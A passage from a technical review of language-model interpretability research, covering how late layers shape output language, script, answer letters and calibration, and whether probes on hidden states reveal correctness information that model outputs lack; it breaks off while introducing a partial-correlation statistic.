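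The English phase doesn't prove that the model answers in English and then translates. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the hidden states aligned with the token vectors of the unembedding matrix. Until about layer 70, they aligned only about 20 percent as closely as a typical token vector does, and the figure then rose to 30 percent. Most of the middle-layer state was therefore irrelevant to the immediate choice of token, and the lens couldn't show it. They suggest that these layers represent a concept, which lies closer to its English word because about 90 percent of the training text was English. They avoided the tuned lens because it would have hidden the English phase.

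Patching experiments support the distinction between concept and language. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* reports that copying hidden states between translation prompts could change either the concept or the language of Llama-2's output without changing the other.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar separation in three newer models. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one. When the good run translated into English, copying at layer 16 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers usually switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so this signal carried the language but not the content.

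Content transferred one layer later. On reading comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another, copying the matching state gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. Copying unrelated states never did better than guessing. The choice of a specific non-English language took effect only at 71 to 88 percent of the three models' depth. This result is weaker because it comes from pairs of closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, and in Gemma at most 12 percent of those outputs switched language. Other token positions, which the experiment left unchanged, may also carry the target language.

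A model can also fail to convert a concept into the right language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) tracked word translation through the last ten layers of Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. The earlier of these layers often gave the right word in the wrong language. The models then converted it into French and Indonesian, but not into Marathi. The output subsystem account describes the Marathi failures fairly well, since the lens showed a correct meaning that was missing from the output. When translating from Telugu, Aya-23 often had no correct word in any language for the late layers to convert.

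### Choosing a script

Hindi speakers write their language in both Devanagari and Latin letters, so a model can change the script of a Hindi word without changing the word. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (*The Latin Substrate*, 2026) studied this choice of script in Llama and Aya models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They also used the logit lens on the older Llama-2-13B as it converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari. From about the middle of the network, the lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va"), and the Devanagari characters appeared only in later layers.

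To find the components that determine the script, the researchers ran the same sentences in both scripts and copied the output of one attention head at a time between the runs. Five heads in Llama-3.1-8B had a large effect, four of them in the last quarter of the network. Replacing all five heads' outputs at every generated token switched the model from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Replacing them only at the first token caused the switch on 36 percent of prompts, and replacing five random heads never did.

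Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters was harder. No small set of heads clearly promoted Latin letters, and replacing the same five heads at every token worked on 77 percent of prompts. When the researchers switched off the ten strongest heads, 20 percent of the Devanagari outputs changed to Latin letters, but no Latin outputs changed to Devanagari. Latin letters therefore seem to be the default, which these heads help replace with Devanagari.

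Heads that Gurgurov and colleagues identified in Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages they tried, including Russian and Greek. On the Content test, this is good evidence for a separable output stage, because the same few heads have the same effect across unrelated languages. The model needs these heads to answer in the right script, so the result isn't evidence of harm. The study tested only languages with established Latin spellings, and other languages may work differently.

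### Attaching an answer to a letter

In a multiple-choice test, a model has to work out which option is right and which letter stands for it. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied these steps using versions of a question that had the right option under different letters. They copied the last token's hidden state from a version whose answer was B into one whose answer was A. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 or later made the model answer B, but copying it at earlier layers had little effect. They traced this to a single attention head in layer 24. They call layer 24 a middle layer, although it is three quarters of the way through the network.

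The state at layer 24 had already determined which option the model would choose, but the logit lens didn't show the chosen letter until a few layers later. Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 raised that letter above the others, and only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contributed much. The MLPs raised all the letters about equally. The letter's probability rose over these layers after the choice was determined, so the rise doesn't show that the model was becoming more confident in the option.

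When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers favoured the letters A to D, which were not in the prompt. The model switched to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29. Qwen2.5-1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that in Olmo, layer 24 determines the position of the correct option and layer 29 adds the label for that position. If the lens gives A at layer 27 and the model outputs Q, both may stand for the first option.

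Failures at this step can look like a lack of knowledge. To separate the two, the researchers told models that corn is yellow and asked them for the letter of the option "yellow". Every model could name the colour when asked directly, so any wrong letter came from the multiple-choice format. Between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, the base version of Olmo went from guessing to almost perfect on this test, though it still did poorly on harder question sets.

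The layer-by-layer results cover only questions the models answered correctly, so they don't show how many ordinary errors come from choosing the wrong letter for the right option. Some probably do, since letter labels and full-text answers failed on different items in Deng's scenarios.

### Several wordings of one answer

Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and so little to "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" gets a higher probability. Similarly, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" over "U.S. of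 A."

Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

"Whirlpool bath" is rare after almost any prompt, so even a small increase in its probability gives it a high score. With the largest GPT-3 model, this scoring method raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier part of another science test. The model was the same each time, so these differences come entirely from how the researchers converted its probabilities into a choice.

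Competition between wordings can't explain every wrong choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition can't change which option wins if the total probability of strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30 and strings outside the list have a total probability of 0.10, the second option would still lose even if it received all of that 0.10.

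Neither study looked inside the models, but the same arithmetic applies to readings from middle layers. Suppose a reading gives "USA" a probability of 0.4, "United States" 0.3, "America" 0.2 and "Canada" 0.1. Its entropy is 1.28. If the late layers then move all the probability of "USA" and "America" to "United States", the entropy falls to 0.33. The model appears much more confident, but the total probability it gives the right country is still 0.9.

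### Does the content differ, or only the form?

Before calling a late change a distortion, one should check whether the two readings differ in content or only in form. A simple way to do this is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that would express the same answer. If $C_a$ is the set of tokens that express answer $a$, its probability at layer $\ell$ is

$$P_\ell(a) = \sum_{t\in C_a} p_\ell(t)$$

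If the same answer ranks first at the middle layer and at the output, the late layers have changed only its form. For the French word "fleur", the set of words that count as the same answer would include both "flower" and 花.

It isn't always clear which tokens belong in a set. When the options are labelled Q, Z, R and X, an A in the middle layers might stand for the first option or only reflect how common A is as a label. One can test this by moving the correct option to another position and checking whether the middle-layer letter changes to match.

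In the letter-counting experiments, the readings 3 and 1 differ in content, so form can't explain the change. The false-example experiments are less clear, because a model that calls a positive review "negative" may have kept its judgement of the review and expressed it in the way the prompt established. If so, its output should still change when the researchers replace a positive review with a negative one.

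A change of form can still lead to a wrong answer. In the cookie problem, the comma led the model to 18 and "invited" led it to the correct 15, though neither token was itself an answer. A push towards common tokens can also change the content directly, if the wrong answer is a more common word than the right one.

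## Confidence adjustment across the late layers and the effect of post-training

A late layer can also change only the model's confidence in an answer, without changing the answer's content or form. Entropy neurons do this in the last layer. Measuring calibration after every layer shows whether earlier layers do it too, and whether the changes bring confidence closer to accuracy.

### Calibration error rises and then falls

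Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure accuracy and calibration error at each layer of four models. The questions came from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The models have 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and each has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31.

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy settles | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
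|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 26 | 25 to 28 | 28 to 31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25 to 28 | 28 to 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 or 17 | 24 | 24 to 28 | 28 to 31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25 to 27 | 28 to 31 |

The late layers first raise calibration error and then lower it. Joshi and colleagues call the drop a confidence correction phase because it ends a period of overconfidence. Suppose a model has settled at 55 percent accuracy and is overconfident in every bin. If its average confidence rises from 60 to 80 percent and then falls to 57, its calibration error goes from 0.05 to 0.25 to 0.02, even if no answer changes. Calibration changes separately from accuracy most clearly in Llama-3-8B, where calibration error starts to rise eight layers after accuracy settles. In Llama-2-7B, the error starts to rise while accuracy is still improving.

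The logit lens can misrepresent what a middle layer has computed, but that matters less here because its readings also show the effect of removing the late layers. The lens skips all later layers, so its reading at layer 28 is exactly what the model would output without layers 29 to 31. Removing those three layers would leave accuracy about the same but make calibration worse. This is evidence for a separable late stage that improves calibration. The late layers could still change some answers without affecting accuracy much, if they spoil about as many as they correct.

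The phase is hard to find on other tasks. When Phi-2 judged film reviews, grammar or everyday causes and effects, its accuracy kept rising gradually through the late layers, so the researchers couldn't separate changes in confidence from changes in accuracy.

### A direction that improves calibration in one model

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that produces the correction. If $A_i$ is the hidden state after layer $i$, they took the average direction of change over Phi-2's last three layers and added a multiple of it to the hidden state:

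$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\|A_i - A_{i-1}\|}, \qquad A'_i = A_i + \eta\,\hat c$$

This lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. Similar directions gave no consistent improvement in Llama-2, Llama-3 or Mistral, so although all four models have the correction phase, only Phi-2 has a known direction that controls it.

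Even in Phi-2, the improvement may not depend on this particular direction. Adding almost any long vector to the hidden state lowers confidence through the final normalization, as entropy neurons do. Comparing the direction with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the improvement is specific to it.

The researchers also tested whether the correction depends on the directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. They removed the smallest 5, 10 or 15 percent of the matrix's singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration error rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. They took this as a sign that these directions play a small part. But entropy neurons act through the divisor in the normalization, and editing the unembedding matrix doesn't change that divisor, so the experiment would have shown almost no effect even if entropy neurons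 produced the whole correction.

### When the correction is too small

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) applied the same method to fake-news detection in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. Instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters labelled articles from three data sets as real or fake by choosing A or B. In all nine combinations of model and data set, calibration error rose and then fell in the upper layers. The final error ranged from 0.016, for Llama on the LUN data set, to 0.289, for Qwen on celebrity news.

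The researchers repeated the test on articles rewritten so that fake ones read like reports from CNN or The New York Times and real ones read like stories from the National Enquirer or The Sun. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 percent of its original value, and calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On the most damaging of the four rewritten sets, every model did worse than guessing. Versions rewritten in a neutral or objective tone did little harm, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop.

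Singh and colleagues describe the rewriting as breaking the model's self-correction, but their figures suggest that a correction still takes place and is far too small. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. For Llama on the rewritten LUN articles, accuracy averaged 0.49 and calibration error 0.335, so average confidence was at most about 0.82 at the output, down from near 0.95 in the preceding layers. On the original articles, confidence at the output was about 0.87, matching accuracy. The rewriting lowered accuracy by 38 points, while output confidence fell by perhaps five points or a little more. The late layers seem to lower confidence by roughly the amount that suits ordinary articles, without detecting that these are misleading.

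### Why pretraining rewards calibration

Pretraining rewards calibration indirectly, through its cross-entropy loss. The average loss is lowest when the probability a model gives its leading answer matches how often that answer is right, which is why lowering a correct token's probability can improve predictions overall. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence alone, such as lowering every 70 percent confidence to 60 percent, would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

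When an answer is longer than one token, learning the adjustment also requires the model to estimate roughly, before its first word, how likely it is to end up giving that answer, such as "Paris" when it is about to write "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including the smallest. Base models that reasoned step by step about maths problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right but only slightly more common than the alternatives.

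This account fits the rise and fall in calibration error. The loss depends only on the output, so training doesn't penalize overconfidence at layer 28 as long as later layers remove it. As Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge, the account predicts good calibration only on material that makes up a reasonable share of the training text. On rare material, bad calibration adds little to the total loss, so training does little to correct it.

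### Languages other than English

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that late layers can make calibration worse. The study tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on translated exam and reading questions. Llama 3's calibration error was 4.6 percent in English and averaged 23.1 percent across 14 other languages.

They also measured calibration at each layer, using the probability it gave to the model's final answer. Accuracy is therefore the same at every layer, and only confidence varies. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best at earlier layers and then got worse. The best calibration came from layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and from layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. This pattern appeared in all eight families and in Llama-3.1-70B.

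Part of this result is almost inevitable, because if a model's confidence starts near zero in the early layers and ends up too high at the output, it must match the accuracy somewhere in between. On maths problems in Bengali, Llama 3 was right 18 percent of the time. One measure of its confidence had a calibration error of 66 percent at the last layer and 1.6 percent at layer 23. The error at layer 23 may be low just because confidence was passing through 18 percent as it rose, so it does not show that this layer contains a better judgement of the answers.

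A second measure, the AUROC, helps separate the two possibilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent means that confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. A general rise or fall in confidence does not change the AUROC. The table gives both measures, in percent, for the exam questions. Zhou and colleagues chose the layers on one set of questions and tested them on another.

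| Source of the confidence | Llama 3: calibration error | Llama 3: AUROC | Aya: calibration error | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 64.1 | 24.4 | 68.3 |
| Last layer, logits divided by one fitted number | 23.4 | 64.1 | 15.4 | 68.3 |
| Best single layer | 14.3 | 71.4 | 17.6 | 66.7 |
| Average of all layers that beat the last | 11.8 | 73.9 | 13.1 | 68.6 |

In Aya, the best earlier layer is slightly worse than the last at telling right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling the last layer's logits improves calibration more than switching to that earlier layer. Aya's confidence seems to pass through the right level and keep rising. In Llama 3, rescaling doesn't help, and earlier layers are clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its last layers make confidence less informative, as the output subsystem account predicts. The effect is larger in Llama-3.1-70B,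 where choosing layers separately for each language raised the AUROC from 65.2 to 79.4 percent.

The output vocabulary could produce a similar effect. If the last layers move some probability from the letter B to another way of writing the same choice, the letter's probability becomes a poorer measure of confidence. Llama 3's accuracy in Chinese was 23.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the answer format caused problems in at least one language. But Zhou and colleagues report the same late decline when they score the full text of each option or let the model write its answer, so scoring by letter can't fully explain the decline.

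#### Distortion or too little data?

A simpler explanation is that models learn less about languages with less training text, and there is good evidence that training data matters. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages, and its calibration error was 5.5 points higher outside English. Qwen3 was trained on twice as much text, covering 119 languages, and its gap was 1.6 points. On reading questions in 122 languages, Llama 3 also had better Brier scores (the average squared difference between confidence and correctness) in languages with more web pages. That correlation is weaker evidence about calibration, because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right.

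A shortage of data can explain why a model is badly calibrated in Swahili, but it doesn't by itself explain why an earlier layer of the same model is better calibrated, since that layer learned from the same text. If Llama 3 had failed to learn how reliable its Swahili answers are, no layer should contain that information.

The two explanations are compatible if the shortage of data mainly affects the late layers. Middle layers represent much of a sentence's meaning in a form that many languages share, so they can use what they learned from English. The late layers do more language-specific work, and Nakkiran and colleagues' argument implies that the loss does little to train them to make the right adjustment for a rare language. They might instead apply an adjustment that suits English. On this view, the late layers distort a better signal because they had too little data to learn from.

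Zhou and colleagues give more weight to English-focused post-training as an explanation. Their comparison can't establish this, because model families differ in both pretraining and post-training. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of one model, layer by layer and in several languages, would show whether the decline is already present after pretraining.

### Why post-training can undo calibration

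Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize a reward instead of predicting text. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that the leading one is right with frequency $a$. The model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the leading answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$R(q) = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With $a = 0.6$, a calibrated model that gives the leading answer 60 percent of the time earns 0.52 on average, while one that always gives it earns 0.60. The reward increases with $q$ whenever $a$ is above one half, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits this push but doesn't reverse it.

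Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the version with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, were both well calibrated. The third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (training a model to favour the better of two answers), was much worse calibrated. Most of the other post-trained models they tested were overconfident.

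#### Where the overconfidence arises

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found nearly the same entropy neurons, which regulate confidence, in base and post-trained models. It concludes that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence, even though they would be the most obvious place for post-training to act. This rules out a change in which neurons regulate confidence, but the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training if their inputs from earlier layers change.

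In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B at every layer on MMLU questions. When the two versions gave the same answer, their logit-lens readings were similar throughout the network, but the tuned version ended with higher confidence. They call this confidence drift. When the answers differed, the readings diverged sharply at a middle layer, which they call process drift.

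A change near the output would produce the first pattern. The second is harder to interpret. Two models that end with different answers must diverge somewhere, and the lens shows little difference between them until a model starts to favour one option letter. The layer of sharpest divergence may therefore only be where the choice first becomes readable, even if post-training changed the computation earlier.

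Luo and colleagues used both patterns to fit, without any correct answers, a single number that divides the tuned model's logits. This reduced calibration error from 10.8 to 2.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7 to 2.4 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. Fitting the number with correct answers gave only slightly lower errors, 1.5 and 2.3 percent. Most of the miscalibration on these questions therefore behaves like a uniform exaggeration of confidence. Dividing the logits does not change any answers, so it cannot correct the cases of process drift in which post-training led the model to a wrong answer.

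Attention heads may also contribute to overconfidence. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by whether they were right and whether their confidence was above 50 percent. They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each head to find which heads each group of answers depended on. Switching off a few heads, typically six to eight, gave slightly lower calibration error on MMLU than dividing the logits by a fitted number. The error was 4.9 rather than 5.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and 8.5 rather than 9.0 percent in Mistral-7B. On medical questions the improvement was larger, from 6.0 to 3.8 percent in Mistral-7B.

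However, the model seems to need many of the heads behind its confident errors for its right answers too. When Ren and colleagues switched off all the heads that supported confident wrong answers, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20 percent, which is below chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy about as much. The study doesn't compare base and post-trained versions of a model, so it can't show that post-training made these heads contribute to overconfidence.

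### Representing entropy and setting it

A post-trained model's confidence depends heavily on who wrote the text it is reading. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the median output entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 on its own chat responses and 1.74 on web text. Its entropy was also lower on its own responses than on other models' responses to the same questions, while the base version showed almost no such difference. So post-training doesn't lower entropy by the same amount on all text, and dividing all logits by one number can't fully undo its effect.

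To find out what sets the entropy, the researchers looked for internal representations of two quantities. One is the entropy of the model's next prediction. The other is surprise, which measures how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction:

$$S = -\ln p(\text{latest token})$$

They sorted hidden states into bins by entropy and averaged the states in each bin, then did the same for surprise. Both sets of averages formed an ordered curve, so an outside observer can recover either quantity from the hidden state. They then pushed the model's hidden states towards the average for a chosen bin and measured the output.

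Pushing towards the entropy averages had almost no effect. Output entropy moved by only 0.04 in chats and 0.06 on web text, although the bins ranged from 0 to 0.93. Pushing towards high-surprise averages raised output entropy and pushing towards low-surprise ones lowered it, by about as much as the bins differed.

The researchers pushed entropy three times as hard as surprise, relative to the distance between averages, but over fewer layers. They steered entropy in layers 4 to 20 and surprise in layers 0 to 39, out of 80. The test could therefore have missed a representation of entropy that takes effect after layer 20. Steering both over the same layers would make the comparison fairer.

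Experiments without steering also support a role for surprise. The researchers appended different tokens to the same text and compared the entropy of the model's next prediction, $H'$, with that of the previous one, $H$. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx \alpha\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

When a model samples from its own distribution, the average surprise equals $H$, so $S - H$ measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. The slope $\alpha$ was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, where the post-trained model became more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

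The entropy representation may be accurate but have little influence on the output, just as a thermometer shows a room's temperature but pushing up its mercury doesn't warm the room. A probe that reads confidence from a middle layer could therefore be highly accurate without finding anything that determines the output's confidence. The representation could still serve another purpose, such as helping the model say how sure it is. Surprise does seem to be one of the causes of the output's confidence, and the steering that worked was confined to the first half of the network, so part of what sets that confidence is present before the late layers begin. G. and Lindsey don't know how this part affects the output. It may work through entropy neurons, which in GPT-2 Small also respond to a signal from much earlier layers.

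## Whether hidden states hold a verdict that the output lacks

The output subsystem account is right only if the model's hidden states hold a better verdict than its output does, because late layers can only distort a verdict that the model has already reached. The main evidence for such a verdict comes from probes that predict from a hidden state whether an answer is right. These probes are often more accurate than the model's output probabilities, and some researchers have concluded that models contain more knowledge than their outputs show.

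A successful probe could be evidence for any of three claims:

1. The hidden states contain information about correctness.
2. The model uses that information.
3. The model has reached a verdict, and its output contradicts it.

A probe alone can support only the first claim, as the letter-counting probes showed. Even if a model uses information about correctness, it may not use it to choose an answer. The output subsystem account depends on the third claim.

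### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that applies equally to hidden states and outputs. A score $S$, computed from the model, rates every candidate answer to a question $q$. If $A$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly:

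$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\bigr]$$

A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score.

The researchers tried three external scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability of the token "True" when they showed the model an answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, which read the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

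They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if the model had not produced it. The probe beat the best external score by 57 percent in Gemma-2-9B, 48 percent in Mistral-7B and 14 percent in Llama-3-8B, an average of 40 percent. These gaps are relative, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5 percent.

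One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
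| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Of the eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probability of writing each answer ranks three correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. But a perfect ranking doesn't require confident judgements. The probe gives neither right answer a probability above one half, and it scores "Volvo" only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

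Gemma never wrote the right answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. On 56 percent of questions, none of a model's 1,000 answers was right. On 9 percent of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once it was added to the candidates. The figure was 7.2 percent when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 percent.

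This limits how much the probe can improve a model's answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been among those samples.

### What the probe might add

The researchers trained each probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's top answer as the right answer and sampled a wrong one at a high temperature, because the model rarely gets such questions wrong otherwise. They kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions, so the probe couldn't learn the facts it was later tested on.

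The probe could still learn what right answers usually look like. Every right answer in its training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while high-temperature sampling tends to produce odder wording. If the probe gave higher scores to names in the dataset's style, it would favour the right answers that the researchers added, which came from the same dataset. This might explain some of the 9 percent, though probably not all of it, because many wrong candidates, such as "BMW", are also ordinary names.

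The internal score also has an advantage in this comparison because its probe was trained on labelled answers, and none of the three external scores were. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better internal score may exist. But a better external score may exist too, and it would shrink the gap.

A more basic limitation for studying late layers is that the probe reads the hidden state after someone has supplied the candidate answer. It tests whether the model can recognise "Volvo Buses", not whether the hidden state contained that answer when the model wrote "BMW". The late layers could have overridden "Volvo Buses" only if it was present in that state, which this experiment doesn't examine.

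Servedio (2025) argues that earlier studies of truthfulness in hidden states often used unrealistic synthetic data, so their results may not carry over to text that models generate. Using the model's own samples avoids this problem.

Numerical estimates also provide evidence of hidden information. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics better than the language model's text output, especially less common statistics. The result held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. The method could also beat the text output without any labelled examples of the statistic being estimated.

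This is good evidence that hidden states contain useful economic information, but the language model may not have computed the estimates itself. Its hidden state for a region might represent how wealthy and how urban the region is, and a linear model could combine these into an estimate of the unemployment rate.

### The choice of output baseline

Whether hidden states contain more than the output depends on how researchers read the output. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score multiple-choice questions. Cloze scoring adds each option to the question separately, without showing the model the other options, and measures the probability the model assigns to that option's text. Lettered scoring lists all the options and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability.

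Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. For each of 50 labelled questions $Q_i$, they subtracted the average state $h$ for the wrong answers $w$ from the state for the right answer $A_i^+$. They then averaged these differences and scored new candidates along the resulting direction:

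$$\delta \propto \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\Bigl(h(Q_i,A_i^+) - \text{mean}_w\,h(Q_i,w)\Bigr), \qquad \text{score}(Q,A) = \delta\cdot h(Q,A)$$

Armstrong and colleagues compared the direction with the model's length-adjusted probability for each option's text. This is a form of cloze scoring, so the model's input never included the other options.

A direction could beat this baseline even if the model's output already contains the answer. Cloze scoring penalises rare wordings such as "whirlpool bath", but the model may still choose the right letter when the prompt lists all the options.

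Lettered scoring would check for this, but it would have an advantage over the direction because it lets the model compare the options, while the direction scores each one alone. A fairer test would use the hidden states and the output from the same lettered prompt.

### Stronger baselines

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a test of this kind on cybersecurity questions. In one task, models had to recall the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

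The baseline classifier was trained on the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. A second version also used the prediction of a probe that read a layer 70 percent of the way through the network. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling errors from other answers.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
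|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 98.9 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 97.1 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 82.2 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 76.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 3.9 |

On recall, the probe scores well by itself but adds almost nothing to the baseline. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 98.3 in Qwen, which left little room for improvement. Extracting the hidden states differently raised the probe's own AUROC from 94.4 to 97.8, but the gain over the baseline rose only to 0.4 points.

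On multiple choice, the hidden states clearly contain some information that the baseline misses, but the amount depends on what the baseline includes. The gain from Llama's hidden states was 6.0 points when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and it fell to 3.9 points when Li and colleagues also gave the baseline the explanation that Llama wrote with its answer.

#### Information in the question

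A probe can also predict errors by detecting hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, subject area and expected difficulty. The probes used the hidden state just before the model began its answer.

For Qwen3-1.7B on a new set of 784 questions, the probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest of these classifiers. It did 3.0 points better on questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff, but 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions among them. These comparisons are slightly biased in the probe's favour, because its score comes from the best of 29 layers. The baseline classifiers also don't use the model's output confidence, so the comparisons don't show how much information the hidden state adds to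 the output.

Results were very different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. On PopQA, the margin was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. One of these models is smaller than Llama 3.2 3B and the other is larger, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests post-training as a likely cause. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no similar step.

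#### Controlling for output confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from output confidence. The target was the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The main statistic was a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. For a probe score $x$, a loss $y$ and a single control $z$, it is

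$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

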